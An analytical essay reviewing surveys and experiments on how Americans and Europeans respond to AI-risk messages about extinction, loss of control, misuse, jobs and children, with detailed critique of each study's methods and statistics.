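The 79% comes from a pilot study by Noah Wilson, an advocate who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. *Effective AI Outreach* describes how he gave each of 100 people in the United States one of four short texts about the risks of AI. Twenty were his friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 for $125.71 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. He asked whether the text had changed how concerned they were about catastrophic risks from AI. Twenty-seven said they were slightly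 more concerned, 31 moderately more and 21 much more. Another 19 reported no change, and 2 were less concerned. About 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

The texts covered expert warnings, AI systems that interpret their goals too literally, an analogy in which an eight-year-old must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company, and a story about people gradually losing control of AI. On a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), the story averaged 1.88, the expert warnings 1.52, the analogy 1.36 and the text on literal goals 1.24. Wilson found no statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.18), and he treats the story's lead as tentative. Even if the lead is real, the story's length could explain it. The story was much longer, and its readers took over four minutes on average, while readers of the expert warnings took about a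 minute and a half.

Wilson is more confident that the texts raised concern, partly because he calculated an effect size of 0.228, which counts as moderate. But that statistic, Cohen's f, measures how far apart the averages for the four texts were, not how much the texts changed anyone's concern. It would have been zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount.

The only evidence that concern rose is therefore people's own reports, and people are bad at reporting how much their views have changed. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that people often answer a question about change by stating their opinion instead. In one of their experiments, participants read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them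 less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants were randomly assigned to read about Cornish with or without the accusation, and then said how likely they were to support him. The accusation had almost no effect on Democrats, and it lowered support among Republicans by 2 points on a seven-point scale. Democrats already disliked Cornish before they heard of the accusation, and had apparently used the question about change to say so.

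Graham and Coppock made 20 such comparisons, one per party for each of ten pieces of information. In 12 of them, the direct question and the experiment showed effects in opposite directions. Some of the experimental effects were close to zero, so their direction was partly luck, but a reliable question would still have matched the experiment more often. When people could state their opinion first, the share who then reported any change fell by 10 percentage points. The survey software company SurveyMonkey found a similar problem when it asked about a new COVID variant. When asked directly, 39% of people said they had become more concerned, compared with 17% in a group that had to imagine how they would otherwise have answered.

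Wilson's readers may have done the same thing. After reading about machines taking over, someone who was already afraid of AI may choose "much more concerned" because it is the closest option to "very concerned". In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 73% of Americans said, without reading anything first, that they were concerned AI could threaten human survival, so Wilson's 79% might largely reflect existing worry. The answer options also favoured an increase, with three for becoming more concerned and only one for becoming less concerned. By Wilson's account, some of his friends and family had listened to him talk about AI risks for months, so they knew what he hoped to find.

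Asking twice is better because people only have to say what they think now, and the researcher works out the change. But people might remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide real changes. Six studies in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* compared asking twice with asking once, and found that asking twice made the results much more precise and introduced little or no bias. Those experiments compared randomly assigned groups, though, while everyone in the Harvard survey attended the same event. Wilson assigned his four texts at random but had no control group.

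### What a control group would add

A control group that answered the same question twice, without reading the argument, would show how much answers change anyway. In the AI Impacts survey, 20% of respondents gave a higher answer the second time, but some of them might have done so without the arguments. If mistakes and second thoughts alone would have moved 15% up and 15% down, the arguments account for only about 5 of those 20 percentage points. People may also think harder about extinction the second time someone asks, which could raise or lower their estimates without any argument.

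Self-selection is a different problem, and a control group would solve only part of it. Harvard could have held a lottery for seats and given the people who missed out the same two surveys at the same times. Comparing the groups would then show how the event affected people who wanted to attend, but not how it would affect people who would never go to a talk about AI and extinction. The audience's average estimate was about 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 24% in the AI Impacts survey. However, the Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

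Using a control group may not remove the bias that comes from people wanting to please the researcher. People who read a warning about AI can guess which answer the researcher wants, but people who read nothing, or an article about gardening, cannot. The music argument in the AI Impacts survey was an unusually good control because its readers also saw an introduction announcing an argument that AI might threaten humanity. They had the same hint about the expected answer and the same chance of making a mistake on the second question. Comparing them with everyone else would come close to isolating the effect of the arguments.

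Unfortunately, only about 45 people read the text about music. The measure here is the percentage of each group who moved up minus the percentage who moved down. The margin of error for comparing the groups is about 18 points, while the arguments' apparent effect was about 5 points. To detect a 5-point effect four times out of five, a survey would need about 2,200 people reading an argument and another 2,200 reading about music.

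## Asking people to choose between messages

In October 2025, 1,063 Americans repeatedly picked the most and least compelling of four messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe caused by AI) did worst. The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, ran the test with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Trippenbach and colleagues, who reported the results, conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". The ranking is good evidence of which of these messages people preferred, but it doesn't support that conclusion.

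### How MaxDiff works

The test used MaxDiff. Each person saw four messages drawn at random from a list of 18 and picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. The respondents came from five online panels and answered on 20 and 21 October. The researchers set demographic quotas and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

Asking someone to pick the most and least compelling of four messages settles five of the six possible comparisons between them. If a person picks A as the most compelling of A, B, C and D, and D as the least, then they find A more compelling than the other three, and B and C more compelling than D. Only the order of B and C is unknown.

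Each person saw 15 screens of four messages, so they saw each of the 18 messages a little over three times. Across the sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times, and any two messages appeared together about 625 times. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025), which used a similar method to rank internet memes, gives a rule of thumb for the number of screens per person: three to five times the number of items, divided by the number on each screen. For 18 messages in fours, that is 13.5 to 22.5 screens, so 15 were enough, though near the lower end.

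The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, and divide by the number of times it appeared. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017), which used the method to measure how positive or negative phrases sound, gives the range as −1 to 1. A message would score 1 if people picked it as best every time they saw it. Here are four messages with invented counts:

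| Message | Appearances | Best picks | Worst picks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 3,500 | 1,225 | 525 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 3,500 | 875 | 875 | 0 |
| Extinction | 3,500 | 525 | 1,225 | −0.20 |
| A divisive message | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |

On every screen, respondents pick one message as best and one as worst. If all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero, however good or bad the messages are. A score of zero means a message is average for its set, and a negative score means only that it is below average. The divisive message also scores zero, although many more people feel strongly about it than about the weapons message.

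Researchers often use a statistical model instead of simply counting picks. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025), a paper about advertising claims, describes models that estimate each item's appeal from everyone's picks. A model can adjust for a message being shown beside strong messages more often than others were. With about 3,500 appearances per message, those chance differences mostly even out, so both approaches should give much the same ranking.

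### The results by theme

The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

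Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that inflation and the cost of living made the threat to jobs feel immediate. Children's safety was also in the news, and people in focus groups kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to AI chatbots. The three messages about children had more similar scores than the messages in any other theme, so the theme's success did not depend on one well-written sentence.

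Mental health did badly largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The theme's other two messages averaged zero, roughly the same as all 18 messages, so without that one, mental health would have ranked in the middle, above inequality and existential risk, instead of among the weakest themes. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people picked each of the other two as best about as often as worst, but it could also be that one did well and the other badly.

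The therapist message may have failed because of how it was written. It starts with praise for AI, then describes a strange experience without explaining how the AI caused it. A plainer sentence about chatbots that encourage delusions might have done much better, and that result would have looked like evidence that people care about mental health.

The researchers kept the messages similar in length to try to make the comparison fair. This prevents a long message from winning because it contains more detail, but it doesn't make the messages equally clear or believable. They also varied the tactic, with some messages stating a risk and others appealing to consensus or telling a story. They found that the theme mattered more than the tactic, and that messages stating a risk did best for jobs and children. A weak existential-risk message could still have lowered its theme's average, as the therapist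 message did.

### Misuse compared with loss of control

The weapons theme was the test's closest match to the misuse argument, and existential risk was its closest match to the loss-of-control argument. If they stand in for those arguments, people preferred the misuse argument. The three weapons messages and three existential-risk messages form nine pairs, which appeared about 5,600 times in total. The sample is large enough to show which of these six messages Americans on these panels preferred. By a rough calculation that the researchers do not report, chance in who took part would change a typical message's score by only 0.02 to 0.04 either way.

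Generalising from six sentences to two families of argument is much harder. Suppose the scores of messages on one theme typically fall about 0.15 above or below the theme's true average (an invented but plausible figure). With three messages per theme, the averages of two themes would need to differ by about 0.34 before we could be confident that one theme was better in general. With 12, a gap of about 0.13 would be enough. Recruiting more respondents would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few messages.

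The themes differ in more than who causes the harm. "Weapons of mass destruction" names a means of killing people that the public feared long before AI, while "existential risk" names the size of the catastrophe. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus that killed everyone, that would be both misuse and an existential risk. If an AI system escaped its developers and shut down a hospital, that would be a loss of control but not an existential risk. The test had no theme for loss of control without extinction, so people may have disliked the talk of extinction rather than the idea that AI could escape control.

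Trippenbach and colleagues think current worries about global security probably also raised the weapons messages' scores. They note that the test ran just before *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States, came to Netflix.

Quinnipiac's poll, which kept the harm the same in both options, also found more worry about human misuse than about autonomous AI agents. This makes it more likely that Americans find misuse more believable. A better choice test would pair messages that describe the same harm in nearly the same words, with a person responsible in one and an AI system in the other. A dozen such pairs, each with a different harm, would show whether people choose the misuse message because of the cause or because of the weapons.

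### Why make people choose?

Asking people to rate each message separately would be simpler, but when every message describes something bad, people tend to rate all of them highly. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows the problem in a survey of 1,007 likely voters from 10 and 11 June. It found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, 84% agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% agreed that companies should hold off on building AI smarter than humans. All three ideas are popular, but a campaigner with room for only one would learn little from these results about which to choose.

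People can also find arguments on opposite sides convincing. In a University of Maryland survey, a majority found it convincing that making AI companies disclose their training data to the government would be overreach, yet 74% favoured the requirement. MaxDiff makes people pick the most and least convincing messages on each screen, so they have to choose even when they find several convincing. Because everyone makes the same number of picks, it doesn't matter that some people would rate nearly everything 9 out of 10 while others would rarely go above 6. Ranking all 18 messages at once would have the same advantages, but few people could do it carefully.

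MaxDiff also needs far fewer people than a controlled experiment. This test used 1,063, while a controlled experiment comparing 18 messages with a control group would need 38,000. That assumes 2,000 people in each group, enough for a margin of error of about 3 points. A campaign could sensibly use MaxDiff to narrow a long list to three or four messages and then run a controlled experiment on those. But if the messages people prefer aren't the ones that change minds, the campaign could discard the most persuasive message in the first step.

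The choice also resembles one that campaigners face. When an advert has room for only one message, they need to know which message is better, even if all of them work. On this evidence, a campaigner who wants most Americans to find an advert compelling should choose a message about jobs or children over one about extinction.

### Does the ranking show that extinction messages are ineffective?

A message can come last in a MaxDiff test and still be effective. Suppose a jobs message raised support for a safety law by 8 points and an extinction message raised it by 6. The MaxDiff ranking could be the same if the jobs message raised support by only 3 points and the extinction message lowered it by 1. Only a comparison with a control group would show whether the extinction message helped or backfired.

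A message's rank also depends on the other messages on the list. An extinction message would probably do better against messages about copyright and the tone of chatbots than it did against messages about jobs and children. Researchers can partly fix this by asking, after each screen, whether people found all, some or none of the four messages compelling. They could then tell whether the lowest-ranked message was less compelling than the others or not compelling at all, though they would still be measuring people's opinion of the message rather than its effect.

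Trippenbach and colleagues argue that choosing between messages mirrors real decisions, since people have to set priorities. This describes a voter deciding which issue matters most fairly well, but it fits adverts less well. Someone who sees a video about extinction isn't choosing between it and three others, and it may persuade them even if they would have found a video about jobs more compelling.

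The researchers wanted to find messages that lead to action, but the test did not measure action. People in their focus groups tended to treat job loss as a personal problem, so a message about jobs might win nearly every comparison and still lead people to plan on retraining rather than writing to Congress.

Average scores are also a poor way to predict which message will get people to act, because a campaign needs only a small share of the public to do so. If one person in ten found an extinction message alarming enough to volunteer, and the other nine found it silly, the message would get a very low MaxDiff score. It might still recruit more volunteers than a jobs message that everyone mildly likes. To check for this, the researchers could report how many people picked an extinction message as best nearly every time they saw one.

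Trippenbach and colleagues support their conclusion with data on Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" were very low throughout, even at their peak in May 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed a statement on the subject. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press was covering Adam Raine's death. This suggests that a story about one child aroused more interest in regulation than years of warnings about extinction. But the story was about a reported death, with a named victim and a lawsuit, while the warnings were mostly about the future, so the difference may be due to comparing an event with a prediction rather than to the two themes. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that search data is volatile and doesn't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

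They also offer psychological reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this applies to AI. The test did not examine why people made their choices.

### Do other tests agree?

Warnings about loss of control and extinction do much better when people rate statements one at a time than their last place would suggest. For example, 59% of Americans supported the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* cautions that people may have been responding to the details of the statement rather than to AI risk in general. In a Future of Life Institute survey published in the same month as the MaxDiff test, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI.

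This is consistent with the ranking, because most people can agree with a warning about extinction and still find a warning about jobs more compelling. In the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and 57% in Seismic's survey of five countries were concerned about jobs. The two worries were about equally common when people were asked about them separately, but in the choice test jobs ranked at the top and existential risk at the bottom. People may care more deeply about jobs even though similar numbers are concerned about each, or the existential-risk messages may have expressed the worry about control poorly.

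It may also be easier to persuade people that AI could escape human control than that it could cause extinction. In a 2026 survey, 84% of likely voters wanted Congress to address losing control of AI, while 59% of adults in a 2023 survey agreed with the extinction statement. This gap is only weak evidence, because the surveys were three years apart, asked different questions and sampled different groups. A choice test could check it by including "AI could escape human control" and "AI could cause human extinction" as separate themes.

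The rating tests differ most from the MaxDiff ranking on inequality. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which US voters rated several political statements about AI. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement said that AI works against "the working man" and is "operating to install a rich and powerful elite". By comparison, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed with a statement by the technology investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created. The complaint about a rich elite is close to the inequality theme, which did badly in the MaxDiff test.

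Several things could explain the conflicting results. The popular statement also mentions workers, liberty and national ideals, so people may have agreed with those parts. It competed with a different set of statements, including at least one that praised AI. Trippenbach's three inequality messages may also have been less stirring. The conflict is another reason not to judge a theme by three messages.

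A campaign may not have to choose between themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a longer script that starts with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and brings up catastrophe later. In MaxDiff, respondents choose between these themes, so it can't measure whether hearing about jobs first makes people more willing to listen to a warning about extinction.

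## Controlled experiments on extinction warnings and other framings

Messages about existential risk came last when Americans had to choose between messages, but only an experiment with a control group can show whether an extinction warning persuades people, has no effect or backfires. The few such experiments suggest that warnings of catastrophe make people more worried, and none found a backfire on average. The only one with a published result on regulation found that the warnings raised support for it. None appears to have compared warnings about loss of control with warnings about misuse.

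### Why an extinction warning might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to expect extinction warnings to fail: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they can't connect to their own lives. People may also resist a message because they feel pressured. Each explanation predicts a different experimental result.

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, the idea that a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They may then play down or reject whatever reminded them. If this happens with AI, people who read an extinction warning should rate the danger no higher than the control group does, and should be less willing to read or talk about it. A sharper test would compare two descriptions of the same AI takeover, one in which everyone dies and one in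 which everyone lives but is permanently powerless, and the version without deaths should be more persuasive.

*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a difficult case for this theory because Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count it among the films that mobilised the public. They reply that nuclear war was not remote in 1983, when every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the Second World War. If they are right, a film full of death can mobilise people when the danger feels real, and the main obstacle for AI warnings would be that the danger feels remote.

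The point about exponential growth comes from the story of a ruler who agrees to pay one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard, doubling the amount with each square, without realizing he will owe about 18 quintillion grains. Someone who underestimates compounding in the same way may dismiss a scenario in which AI systems build better AI systems and surpass humans within a few years. If this is why warnings fail, adding a good explanation of compounding should help them persuade more people.

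Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so a warning about one gives readers little to relate to. A warning about a given harm should therefore work better when it involves the reader's own family, work or town.

Reactance is resistance to pressure, motivated by a wish to protect one's freedom to decide. Someone who hears "act now or everyone dies" may cling to their opinion or move away from the speaker's. If reactance made a warning backfire in an experiment, the people who read it would be less worried than the control group, or less supportive of regulation, by more than chance would explain. An effect near zero would show that the message was weak, but not that it had backfired.

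### Do warnings raise concern?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the largest test. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments in the first half of 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about either existential dangers, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style.

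The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested.

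The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone can believe that AI could cause extinction without expecting it to, and Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that the question may mix different judgements. The result is good evidence that the headlines changed what people thought AI could do, but weaker evidence that they changed what people expected to happen.

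In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes a smaller experiment in which she asked about risk more directly. For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. Each article said that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused them or because they got out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

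The fearful article raised ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of readers of the fearful article called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also only a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating, which suggests that few of them reacted against the warning. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others. A harsher warning may therefore lose some of its effect because readers doubt it, though here the fear it caused more than made up for that.

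An extinction warning had no clear effect in an older experiment. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested single sentences on 1,936 US adults in March 2020. The "Pandora's box" sentence was that some people say AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". The "social progress" sentence was that some people say AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Participants then said whether they supported AI development, public funding for AI research and a ban on AI.

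On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence, 2.50 in the control group and 2.59 after the social progress sentence. Support differed significantly between the two sentences, but neither average differed significantly from the control group's.

This was a weak message, but it didn't backfire. Support for AI fell slightly, as expected. Bingaman and colleagues do not report a range for the effect, but a rough calculation from their published averages gives a plausible range from a fall of 0.21 points to a rise of 0.03. The warning might have had no effect or a modest one, but a large backfire is very unlikely. The warning was also very gentle, a single sentence beginning "Some say".

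Some participants saw pictures of menacing film AIs, including a robot from *The Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such imagery makes AI takeover seem like fiction. The pictures had no overall effect by themselves, but support for AI was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw them with the Pandora's box sentence. We would expect higher support in this group if the pictures had made people dismiss the warning, but the group included only about one participant in 14.

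### Do they raise support for regulation?

Johanna asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three of her articles raised support compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that hope works better than fear. When she asked about a six-month pause on some AI development, the fearful article had the strongest effect.

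She suggests that the hopeful article did well on regulation because its readers were more likely to believe that regulation would work. This is plausible, and it would mean that a warning should include a remedy. However, she randomly assigned the articles but not the beliefs, and people who already supported regulation may simply have expected more of it. She also used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could have caused the results. She says she tested too many things and asks readers to treat the findings with caution.

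Other experiments show how warnings about everyday harms affect support for regulation. In May 2024, researchers had one group of Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's potential benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Another group read an equally long article on the risks in the same areas, such as students no longer learning to write. A control group read only a definition of AI. The article on risks raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. The article on benefits did not lower it.

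The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which is a problem for the comparison because the control group had no article to skip. The final analysis included 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. If the removals caused much of this difference in size, the groups were no longer alike on average, because the article groups had lost their least patient members.

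In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested warnings about a single present harm. They gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text about AI and the environment, attributed to a scientist or a journalist. The negative texts described the energy AI consumes, and the positive ones described the energy it could save. The choice of messenger made little difference.

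The negative texts raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with a control group average of 42. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction and used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.027. A two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the evidence is fairly weak. The positive texts lowered support by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant even with a one-sided test.

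The negative texts also lowered people's stated intention to use AI by 9.3 points, but had no clear effect on willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription or on whether people preferred an AI-enabled thermostat to a traditional one. People may find it easier to say they will use AI less than to turn down a particular product. The thermostat question measured only a stated preference, since nobody had to buy one.

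In both experiments, the message had its largest effect on the belief it addressed and a much smaller effect on support for regulation. The table gives each effect as a share of its scale's full range.

| Outcome | Environmental warning (Brodeur and colleagues) | Article on everyday risks (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| The belief the message was about | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| A broader view of AI | 5.3% | 11.2% |
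| Support for regulation | 2.7% | 3.5% |

The broader view is about AI's effect on humanity in the experiment on the environment, and about whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits in the other. These questions differ too much for the table to show which message worked better. But in both experiments, the effect on views about regulation was at most about a quarter of the effect on the main belief.

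The ceiling problem and distrust of the government are both likely reasons. If extinction warnings follow the same pattern, the headlines that moved beliefs about AI's capability by 7% of the scale would move support for regulation by only 1% or 2%. This is a guess from two experiments on other subjects, but it suggests that an extinction warning could clearly raise concern while changing support for regulation too little for most experiments to detect.

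### Catastrophe and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about bias, misinformation and job loss. They designed their experiments to test this because some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes.

In the first experiment, the existential headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms. In the second, they lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this apparent distraction from present harms. Seriousness ratings there were 0.11 points higher with the existential headlines, a difference that could easily be chance.

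Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. More surprisingly, they gave both kinds of harm about the same score for how significant the impact would be if it happened. Taken literally, these scores would mean that human extinction is no worse than biased software. People may have used the top of the scale for anything they considered grave, or found extinction too far-fetched to rate seriously. Either way, a message that only stresses how bad extinction would be may not make people treat it as far worse than present harms.

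The result also applies only to individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people's tendency to see AI as human, notes that the result doesn't show how talk of extinction affects funding or regulators' attention. A minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose among problems that a survey respondent can worry about all at once.

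*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a preregistered, randomised British trial that the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The trial measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act on different AI harms after reading about them. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100.

This result supports the ranking from the American choice test, using a different method in another country. It makes it more likely that campaigners who want volunteers should lead with something other than extinction. But as with the choice test, the extinction text's last place doesn't show that it put anyone off, and stated willingness to act is not the same as support for a law.

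No experiment from 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to a message about loss of control or one about misuse and compared their support for regulation. Johanna's articles described both, so they can't show the effect of each separately. No 2026 experiment seems to have compared how messages about catastrophe and present harms affect support for regulation, either.

Hoes and Gilardi may already have data that could answer part of the question. In their second experiment, in May 2024, they assigned people to existential or present-harm headlines and asked about support for AI governance and policies. The main text of their article doesn't report results for this outcome or for the petition they also asked about, but the data are in a public archive. Anyone could use them to compare the two kinds of headline, but not to compare warnings about loss of control with warnings about misuse.

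Comparing two messages requires many people, because the difference between their effects is usually smaller than the effect of either. If a loss-of-control message raised support for a law from 50% to 53%, and a misuse message raised it to 55%, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point difference.

### Which explanations hold up?

The experiments contradict the prediction that people who read about extinction will refuse to take the danger more seriously. Hoes and Gilardi's readers rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, and Johanna's rated the risk as higher. Readers of either the fearful or the hopeful article were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about AI risk. People trying to put death out of their minds should have been less inclined to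 do either.

But paid participants have to read the warning, or at least look at it, while people on social media who dislike thinking about death can scroll past it. None of these experiments measured that kind of avoidance, which may be the kind that matters most to a campaign. An experiment could test it by showing people several headlines and recording which ones they open.

Nobody has tested whether warnings fail because people underestimate exponential growth. Testing this would require giving two groups the same warning and explaining exponential growth to only one of them.

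The explanation about personal relevance has some indirect support. Messages about extinction did badly in the British trial, and messages about jobs and children did well in the American choice test. However, job loss is also more likely than extinction, easier to picture and harder to dismiss as something from a film, and these or other differences could explain the results.

*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* adds a small piece of evidence. Reading about social networks on which only AI agents talk to each other made people see AI as more of an existential threat, especially if they used AI heavily. Perhaps heavy users found the subject more relevant, but they also differ from other people in age, work and knowledge of AI, which might explain the result instead. An experiment to test the effect of relevance would keep the harm the same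 and vary only how close it was to the reader.

The experiments also contradict the prediction that warnings would backfire on average. The closest result to a backfire was in AI Impacts' first poll, where most people lowered their estimates of the danger, but they had read counterarguments along with the warning. Reactance could still occur in a minority. If a warning made ten people more worried for every three it annoyed, the average would rise and the three would be hard to detect. Researchers have used real petitions about job loss to test a separate question, whether a message can change people's opinions and still make them less likely to act.

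### Do warnings work as hype?

Some critics object to extinction warnings because the warnings alarm people. They say the warnings are free advertising, since a technology that could destroy humanity sounds extraordinarily powerful and the companies building it sound extraordinarily important. If so, people who read one should afterwards expect more of AI in areas the warning didn't mention, such as medicine. They should also think more highly of AI companies, or be keener to use and invest in their products.

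Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised ratings of what AI could do, most reliably ratings of its capability to cause catastrophe, which was the subject of the headlines. That alone doesn't make them hype. A warning that a chemical plant could explode also makes the plant seem more powerful, but it isn't an advertisement. The second experiment included a question about AI's perceived power in general, which could be more revealing, but the article's main text gives no result for it.

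In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans the same or similar questions before and after giving them a set of articles to read. One set, called the Doomsday packet, warned of catastrophic risks from AI and compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. The researchers analysed the answers of 97 people who read it.

Readers of the packet took a much less favourable view of AI's impact on society and lost confidence that testing could make it safe. But their answers hardly changed on whether AI would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether people would prefer it to them, and whether it would replace human experts and human contact. The data fitted no change in the combined score for these questions about seven times better than a change. If the warning had worked as an advertisement, we would expect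 readers to rate AI's future abilities more highly.

This is modest evidence from a small group. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with those readers' earlier answers, although they could have used the people assigned to neutral articles as a control group. They asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after the reading, which may explain some of the fall in confidence. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising for a text about catastrophe and suggests that the survey could miss real changes. The question about AI's overall impact was the same both times, and the change in answers was far too large to be chance.

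Critics also blame hype on language that describes AI as if it were a person. The other 718 participants read neutral articles that either used such language, for example about how models "think", or avoided it. For nearly every outcome, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two versions, at least straight after reading. A campaigner who writes that an AI system "wants" something may be inaccurate, but one such article probably does little to make readers overestimate what AI can do.

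The evidence so far therefore counts weakly against the claim that extinction warnings make ordinary readers more impressed by AI. The claims that warnings make people think AI companies are more important or want to invest in them remain untested, because none of these experiments reported results on either. A survey of the public would also provide little information about the few investors who supply most of the money.

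Investment figures can't show whether talk of extinction increases spending on AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that both could have risen because of ChatGPT. Its success attracted investors, and the faster development that followed gave people more reason to worry.

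## Controlled experiments on job loss, including petition signing

Job loss ranked first when Americans chose between messages about AI, and controlled experiments show that warnings about it can also change people's answers. In the largest experiment, a politician's warning about jobs raised by 6.7 percentage points the share of people who wanted policymakers to intervene. But it had no clear effect on whether people were willing to sign a petition, and it did little to change which policies they wanted.

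### Three speeches by an invented politician

Battiston and colleagues ran the experiment between 10 October and 4 November 2024, with 3,700 to 4,000 people in each of the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned people either to a control group, which read nothing, or to read one of three short speeches by an invented politician.

- In the optimistic speech, automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and the politician promised to promote them.
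- In the pessimistic speech, they would mean fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the gains going to "tech tycoons". The politician promised to protect workers.
- In the balanced speech, the effects were uncertain, and the politician promised to do both.

Readers had to pass a short quiz on the speech to continue. Everyone then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI, and gave two reasons in their own words.

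In the control group, 64% wanted intervention. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced speech by 4.0, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. The decrease is the least certain of the three effects, with a p-value of 0.033 in the main analysis, which adjusts for people's characteristics, but 0.095 in a simpler test in the appendix.

The pessimistic speech also made people 12.1 points more likely to give job losses as a reason. Most of that rise came from the small group who had earlier written something hopeful about AI and work. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so most people already believed what they heard in the speech. The speech did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their own job, so they seem to have been thinking about workers in general.

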